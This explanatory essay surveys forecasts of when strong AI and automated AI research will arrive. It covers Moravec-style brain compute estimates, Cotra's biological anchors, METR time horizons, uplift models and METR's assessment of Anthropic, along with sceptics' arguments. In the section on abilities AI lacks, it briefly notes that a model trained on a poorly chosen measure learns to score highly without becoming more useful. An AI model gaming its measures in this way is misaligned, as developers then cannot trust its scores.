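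By 1998 Moravec was arguing that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Strong AI would have to wait until a computer as powerful as the brain cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The wait for cheap hardware does not explain the failure of an earlier forecast. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote in the 1970s, suggested that machines could equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". He had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded.

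### Brain-sized hardware today

Computers of this speed are now common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports on its page *Our latest work* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI uses, so these TPUs average about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ each.

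The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If its computers draw one gigawatt, as a round figure, that is enough power to run about 700,000 H100 chips, since each chip and its share of a server use about 1.4 kilowatts. Those H100s would do about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Newer chips would do more on the same power.

| Estimate or machine | Operations a second |
|---|---|
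| The brain, by Moravec's 1998 estimate | 10¹⁴ |
| Probably enough to match the brain, according to Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ |
| One new AI chip (average TPU, 2026) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| The brain, by Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁷ |
| One data centre (Colossus 2, assuming one gigawatt) | at least 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Almost certainly enough, according to Carlsmith | 10²¹ |

One chip exceeds Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain's computing power, and 40 chips reach Bostrom's figure. Slow computers are therefore unlikely to be the reason strong AI does not yet exist.

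But a single chip probably could not run a program that stores as much as a brain does. Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each synapse, or 10¹⁴ bytes. He and Bostrom expected computers to keep having about one byte of memory for each operation per second, as they always had. An H100 has 80 billion bytes, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a byte for each operation per second. Storing one byte per synapse would take about 1,250 H100s.

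Fast hardware also doesn't provide the software. By 2020 a $10,000 chip could already do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, but Carlsmith warned that his estimates did not mean human-level AI would come soon. Developers create neural networks by training them, which takes far more computation than running them. One image-recognition network Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

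### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked when developers would be able to afford to train strong AI, rather than run it. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls her 2020 report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s.

Cotra began by estimating how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she based her guesses on several biological quantities, the "anchors". One was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, the total is 10²⁴ operations. The methods of 2020 were worse at learning than a brain, so they would need more. The largest anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done during evolution.

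For other anchors, Cotra assumed a neural network that uses about as much computing as a brain when it runs. She then estimated how much computing it would take to train the network on tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Longer tasks require more computing because the network has to run for longer before an attempt can be judged a success or failure. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined them into one probability distribution.

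She then projected that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, chips would become cheaper, and companies would spend more on their largest training runs. For each year, she compared the computation developers could afford with the distribution of what training might require. If they can afford 10³⁰ operations in some year, and 30 percent of the distribution lies below that amount, the chance that strong AI is affordable by then is 30 percent. In Cotra's forecast, the chance reached 50 percent in about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

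### Whether the anchors bear on how AI gets built

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computing the brain uses has no known connection with the amount engineers will need. The date of strong AI depends on how much computing power is available and how much a mind requires, which in turn depends on how much people know about building minds. Forecasters can chart the available computing power, but they have no way to measure how much a mind would require at a given level of knowledge. A new idea can suddenly change that amount. Alexander compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build in 1920.

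Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's median was too late, because if existing methods weren't going to produce strong AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

Defenders of the approach argued that once enough computing power was available, companies would have decades and strong incentives to remove any other obstacle. They never claimed that developers would build AI exactly as the model assumes. Alexander adds that by early 2026 no new paradigm had appeared, and that AI had improved through more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. He also finds that the stranger anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. A model that keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours to days, gives almost the same dates.

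*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) answers that such cancelling is not evidence that the middle anchor is right. Multiplying five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, typically gives a result within a factor of five of the truth, because some errors offset one another. But this fails if one guess has nothing to do with reality. More than 90 percent of the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, whose computing has no bearing on how humans became intelligent. The essay argues that the method's other estimates therefore deserve little trust.

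The essay also argues that a new paradigm did appear. Since 2024 developers have made AI more capable by letting it work longer on a problem before answering, and the essay counts this as the kind of advance Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter replies that the extra work soon costs more than hiring a person, so the gain cannot be repeated many times. Alexander considers the advance important but too small to count as a new paradigm.

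David Schneider-Joseph makes a more specific criticism in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that 2020's algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this mostly on how other inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet if algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, roughly the rate Cotra assumed, twenty years of progress should cut the computation needed about 190-fold. Her starting point was therefore not really an estimate of 2020's algorithms, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the anchors are not tied to the way people build AI.

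### Which inputs proved wrong

Alexander nevertheless blames the late median mainly on the assumption that algorithms improve by 30 percent a year. Later estimates by Epoch AI put the gain at about threefold a year. Over ten years, training becomes 14 times more efficient at the first rate and 59,000 times more efficient at the second.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. According to Alexander, progress on that task was slow because researchers had already made the easy improvements, while the most advanced systems had much more room to improve. Cotra lowered her estimated rate of progress further because she expected progress to be slower towards a broad goal than on a narrow test. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any of the model's other main inputs.

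Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, although she did not allow for longer training runs. "Effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander estimates that it must grow by about twelve powers of ten, which would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

He also reports that Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model gives a date of 2030 with the newer figures. But better data may account for only part of such a change. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), another recalculation of Davidson's model, faster growth in computing and algorithms moves full automation of the economy from 2040 only as far as late 2034. The rest of the shift, to about 2030, depends on a judgement that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.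 The article acknowledges that this judgement is hard to support with data.

The threefold rate may also need correcting. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the least computation any developer needed to match a given level of ability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Matching another developer's achievement with less computation may be easier than achieving it first, so this rate need not apply to the most advanced systems. But a forecast that depends so heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress cannot be precise while measurements of that rate differ this much.

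The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on the brain have a "surprisingly good track record". It means those of Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and notes that around 2000 Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Those dates look better than they once did mainly because they agree with the forecasts that many people make today, and neither has yet been confirmed. The project no longer uses the brain to estimate how much computing AGI will take in its own forecast. Instead, it extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which it considers better evidence.

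## The case that today's AI will get there first by automating AI research

The newer argument for strong AI within a few years is that AI will automate AI research. It requires neither a model of the brain nor an estimate of the brain's computing power. AI companies improve their systems by writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Their own AI already writes much of the code and does a growing share of the other work. If it keeps improving at its recent rate, it will soon be able to do the whole job, and many people who accept the argument expect this in 2027 or 2028. AI research would then speed up, and AI would design systems with the abilities that today's systems lack.

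Good's feedback loop could therefore start before strong AI exists. The AI Futures Project places the turning point at a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The leading companies say they are part of the way to automating AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but for now people set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. At Anthropic, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that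 this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

These figures show that AI is helping with AI research, but not how soon it could do the research without people. Forecasters have mostly estimated that from the length of the tasks AI can complete and how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

### How long a task AI can complete

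METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, produces the best-known measurement. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes nearly every task that takes a person ten minutes, half of those that take an hour and almost none that take a day. The model itself may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour.

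The time a task takes a person was a good predictor of whether a model would succeed at it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is because AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on a computer, usually have the knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year (12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10). It would reach 270 hours, or seven working weeks, in November 2027 and 2,700 hours, well over a working year, in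 November 2028. Few AI research projects would take one person longer than that, which is why the trend persuades many people that AI research will soon be automated.

METR's estimates for the best models have wide margins of error because it has few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. When a model solves nearly every task, the set also can't show where the model's limit lies. Early in 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, in a post quoted by Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" in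 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

Errors in the human times have a limited effect on a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date at which they reach a given length by only about four months.

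Steady doubling of the time horizon also doesn't have to mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. The tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked, but the best models passed the 30-minute mark in 2025.

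A more serious limit is that METR's horizons come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever worked. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as it does for a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also set tasks that call for judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. An AI researcher has to decide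 which experiments are worth running, so a horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to how well models can do the part of the job that is hardest to automate.

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated researcher would need. It could be a month or ten years, and at the current rate of progress AI would reach the second about two years after the first.

### From faster programmers to an automated coder

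In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, because it has a clearer endpoint. Their August forecast was for an "Automated Coder", an earlier milestone than an SAR. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The simplest version of the forecast has three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo thought this was doubling every 5 months. It has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, since 2 to the power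 of 4.25 is 19:

4.25 doublings × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

If the uplift in August was instead only 1.2, uplift minus one has to grow 95-fold, from 0.2 to 19. That takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, which moves the date to May 2029. Cutting AI's present contribution by four-fifths therefore delays the Automated Coder by only a year. The doubling time matters more, because the wait is proportional to it. With the original uplift and a doubling time of 10 months, the Automated Coder would not arrive until early 2030.

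The evidence for these inputs is poor. In one study, METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's 2 is a compromise between such figures. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually good, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

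Surveys of this kind may deserve little trust. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample and the wording, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate the effect of AI on their work. If employees exaggerate by the same factor every time, the growth rate may still be roughly right, but not if growing enthusiasm leads them to exaggerate more.

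In August, the three forecasters' overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070. All three forecasts assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as technology allowed. The forecasters also ran their full model using time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue in turn. The resulting dates were similar, which they found somewhat encouraging.

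### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published evidence on how fast a leading company is improving its AI, the quantity that matters most to the argument. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, putting in roughly the hours of two or three full-time workers. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores (results on standard tests), training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, though METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR took no payment for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

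METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on its team agreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. But Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out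 that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also concedes that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger. The 1.4 figure may be the better guide for a forecast about AI in general, since some of one company's acceleration could come from catching up.

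METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. AI is still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

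Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. Partway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The public can examine a benchmark trend, but that trend is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a threefold one. Accepting a figure near 2, and AI as the main cause, therefore depends largely on trusting METR. METR is a more credible source than Anthropic because it controlled its own conclusions and disclosed where the redactions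 mattered.

### Why twice the progress takes far more than twice the work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI is doubling progress, it is speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, and she gives her own opinion rather than METR's.

Models improve through more training compute and better software. Compute has not accelerated, so any extra speed has to come from software. If software normally provides half of all progress, it must go three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because the average of 3 (software) and 1 (compute) is 2. If it provides two-thirds, it must go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

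Better software, in turn, comes from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress varies with the square root of each. Without more computing power, a company then needs four times as much work to double its progress and nine times as much to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speedup must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She settles on a speedup of roughly tenfold.

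Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate that tripling software progress would take nine times as much work. But the staff figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate also depends on how much she assumes work and computing power each contribute to progress. If work counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, tripling progress would take about five times as much work.

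Even so, the contrast with Kokotajlo's August inputs is large. If the present uplift is 10 instead of 2, uplift minus one has to double only about once, from 9 to 19, and the wait shrinks from 21 months to five. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo's figure was for coding and Cotra's is for research work as a whole.

### How the forecast moved to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the project's forecasters now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 percent chance that one would arrive before 2029. METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which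 is close to strong AI, would arrive before 2028.

They combined METR's estimates to conclude that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough way to get there is to take 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark figure, which is about 0.7. In August the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. They then tried several ways of dating the SAR:

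| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup for each point gained on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
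| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All but one of the methods point to 2027, but they are far from independent. Most use METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal figures or both, so an error in those would move several of the dates at once. The forecasters had also found agreement between methods reassuring in August, less than three months before the evidence surprised them. The earliest date comes from the few simulated futures to which the model had given a very low probability. When the forecasters also required those futures to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

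Lifland and colleagues acknowledge several of the weaknesses. They published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. But most of the simple methods leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, which would make their dates too late. The forecasters could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong, so they do not know whether the corrected one has the same fault.

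### Readers who doubt the new date

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts most of the argument but not the project's confidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. Measurements of past progress are noisy, and a small change in an exponential growth rate can shift a forecast date considerably.

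He also thinks METR's assessment should not have changed so many minds. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was less than a factor of 2, but its private central estimate was only just below that. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise the same rate as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule that explanation out.

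In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Ramez Naam objects to the extrapolations themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons projected from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their AI completes in practice. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. One possible reply is that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies, but Naam notes that it has not published the data needed to check this.

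OpenAI's own results show uneven progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. The 46 percent success rate suggests a time horizon of roughly three hours for real research, about a ninth of the 27 hours that METR measured. If that ratio stayed the same, agents would reach a given time horizon on real work about three doubling periods later than on the tests, or eleven months at the current rate. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam expects, the delay will be longer, but test results can't show how much longer.

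## The case for longer timelines

People who expect strong AI after 2036 have also shortened their timelines, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* remarks. Some argue that intelligence gets harder to understand or improve as researchers make progress. Others point to things that any competent employee can do and AI can't, or to how slowly people adopt new technology. Some doubt only the singularity and expect AI to keep improving quickly without one.

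### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045 required "a massive acceleration" in understanding every part of the human brain. They saw no sign of one and thought a "complexity brake" made it unlikely. They wrote that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

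In a simple model of such a brake, each discovery about the brain takes twice as much work as the one before, and the amount of work neuroscientists can do doubles every ten years. They would then keep making about one discovery every ten years, even though their effort grows exponentially.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways to get the software for human-level AI: developing a detailed theory of the brain, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045. To duplicate a brain, engineers would need to know how each part behaves as well as have a good scan. Building from scratch would also be slowed by complexity, and AI research did not seem to them to be improving exponentially.

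Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of growth itself rises. He answered the claim of endless variety in the brain with the argument from genome size that he had used against Myers. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. Computers solved one planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

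Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* with an argument much like Hanson's earlier one, that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered this with their point about the behaviour of the parts.

AI Impacts judged the dispute unresolved because neither side had a good measure of how far researchers had to go or how fast they were moving. Since then, the complexity brake has described neuroscience much better than AI. Developers built today's AI systems from scratch, without first needing a theory of intelligence. Allen and Greaves had thought this approach was far from success and unlikely to speed up. Human-level AI may still not arrive by 2045, but slow progress in neuroscience is no longer much of a reason to expect a delay.

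In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a more pessimistic forecast for similar reasons. He guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He gave it little thought for the same reason he gave little to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve: researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that came first. Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away.

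P versus NP is still open, but on November 25, 2026, after a week of AI results in his field, Aaronson wrote on his blog that for the first time he felt a proof was not far away. This supports Yudkowsky's point that experts find it hard to judge how far off a solution is, though it doesn't show that human-level AI is close.

### A brake on AI research

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, applies the complexity brake to AI research itself in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). An intelligence explosion requires each model to bring a larger improvement than the last, without the process losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models already help build their successors, but he expects so much friction that progress will be more linear than exponential.

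Part of the friction is that the automated work is narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert thinks over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. While he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, enthusiasts similarly expected "AutoML" software to take over the design of models, but it never changed his job.

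He also doubts that large numbers of agents will help much. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole can go. Fast emulations that have to wait for experiments face the same limit. If human judgement takes up a fifth of a project, no number of agents can make it more than 5 times as fast. The limit disappears if AI also takes over the human fifth, which is an assumption of the forecasts for 2027.

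METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is evidence against linear progress. It is weaker evidence against Lambert's reasons, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where he expected AI to help most. Salvaggio (2026) gives another reason for caution in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*: Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

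Even a real acceleration might not sustain itself. In September, before METR's assessment appeared, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for the acceleration to sustain itself, even before counting any limits from scarce computing power. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

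### Abilities that AI still lacks

A more direct argument for longer timelines is that AI lacks some abilities altogether. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, defended it in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an Epoch AI discussion with a colleague. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he expected AI to take at least another 30 to 35 years to transform the economy, because acting independently in the world might be a much harder problem than any specialised skill. He relied partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and algebra are easy for computers, while things a small child does without effort, such as picking up a toy, are hard. On this view, AI's success at tasks like chess is weak evidence about when it will manage what a small child can do.

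AI no longer lacks the ability to do long, original reasoning, at least in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. A year earlier, Byrnes had used the same problem as an example of one that billions of dollars might not have solved. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but says that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

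The proof is much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check in this way. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, the seven mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, but cannot be his video editor. A human editor gradually learns from Patel's corrections what he wants, and models' inability to learn on the job like this remains a serious obstacle. Patel has argued for the past year and a half that it limits their usefulness, and he still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything.

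Physical skill has improved, but AI is well short of human reliability. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a language model, but an employer would not accept that failure rate from a human worker. Specialised models do better. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a real humanoid packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. If each part carries an independent 4 percent risk of failure, the robot would pack 20 parts without a mistake only 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

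Clumsy robots could delay full automation of labor (FAOL) by years without delaying strong AI or the automation of AI research. Poor judgement by AI systems could delay both of these. The evidence on judgement still favours the sceptics, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI research needs less of this judgement than it seems to. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He expects AI trained to improve such scores to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. The resulting systems would have the abilities today's systems lack.

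Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing the measure is most of the work. A model trained on a bad measure learns to get high scores without becoming more useful. Lambert similarly argues that the model with the lower measured error is often not the one people find more productive. Patel replies with a study that he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, did on why the first stage of training improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the gain than better model designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it more carefully and generated more of it artificially. Patel takes this to mean that AI good at machine-learning research could make such improvements without experts from other fields. That seems right, but somebody had to recognise which data was better, and the study does not show that AI can do that unaided.

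### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. They expect its economic and social effects to take decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). By "normal" they mean that people will have to work out how to use AI, as factory owners had to with electric motors. The term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor, since Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

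In slides for a talk on the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early use, and the longer process in which people and organisations adapt. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Tests of models measure only the invention, not whether the products are useful. Each later stage has its own speed limits, which a better model does not remove.

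Programming is an early test. In a later note, Narayanan recalls predictions that software output would increase enormously and engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have now roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He argues this is because AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people still do the necessary work between tasks, which is hard to specify.

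Narayanan expects the same pattern inside AI companies, even if AI eventually does every task that researchers can define. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. But he treats the precedent of programming as only a default expectation.

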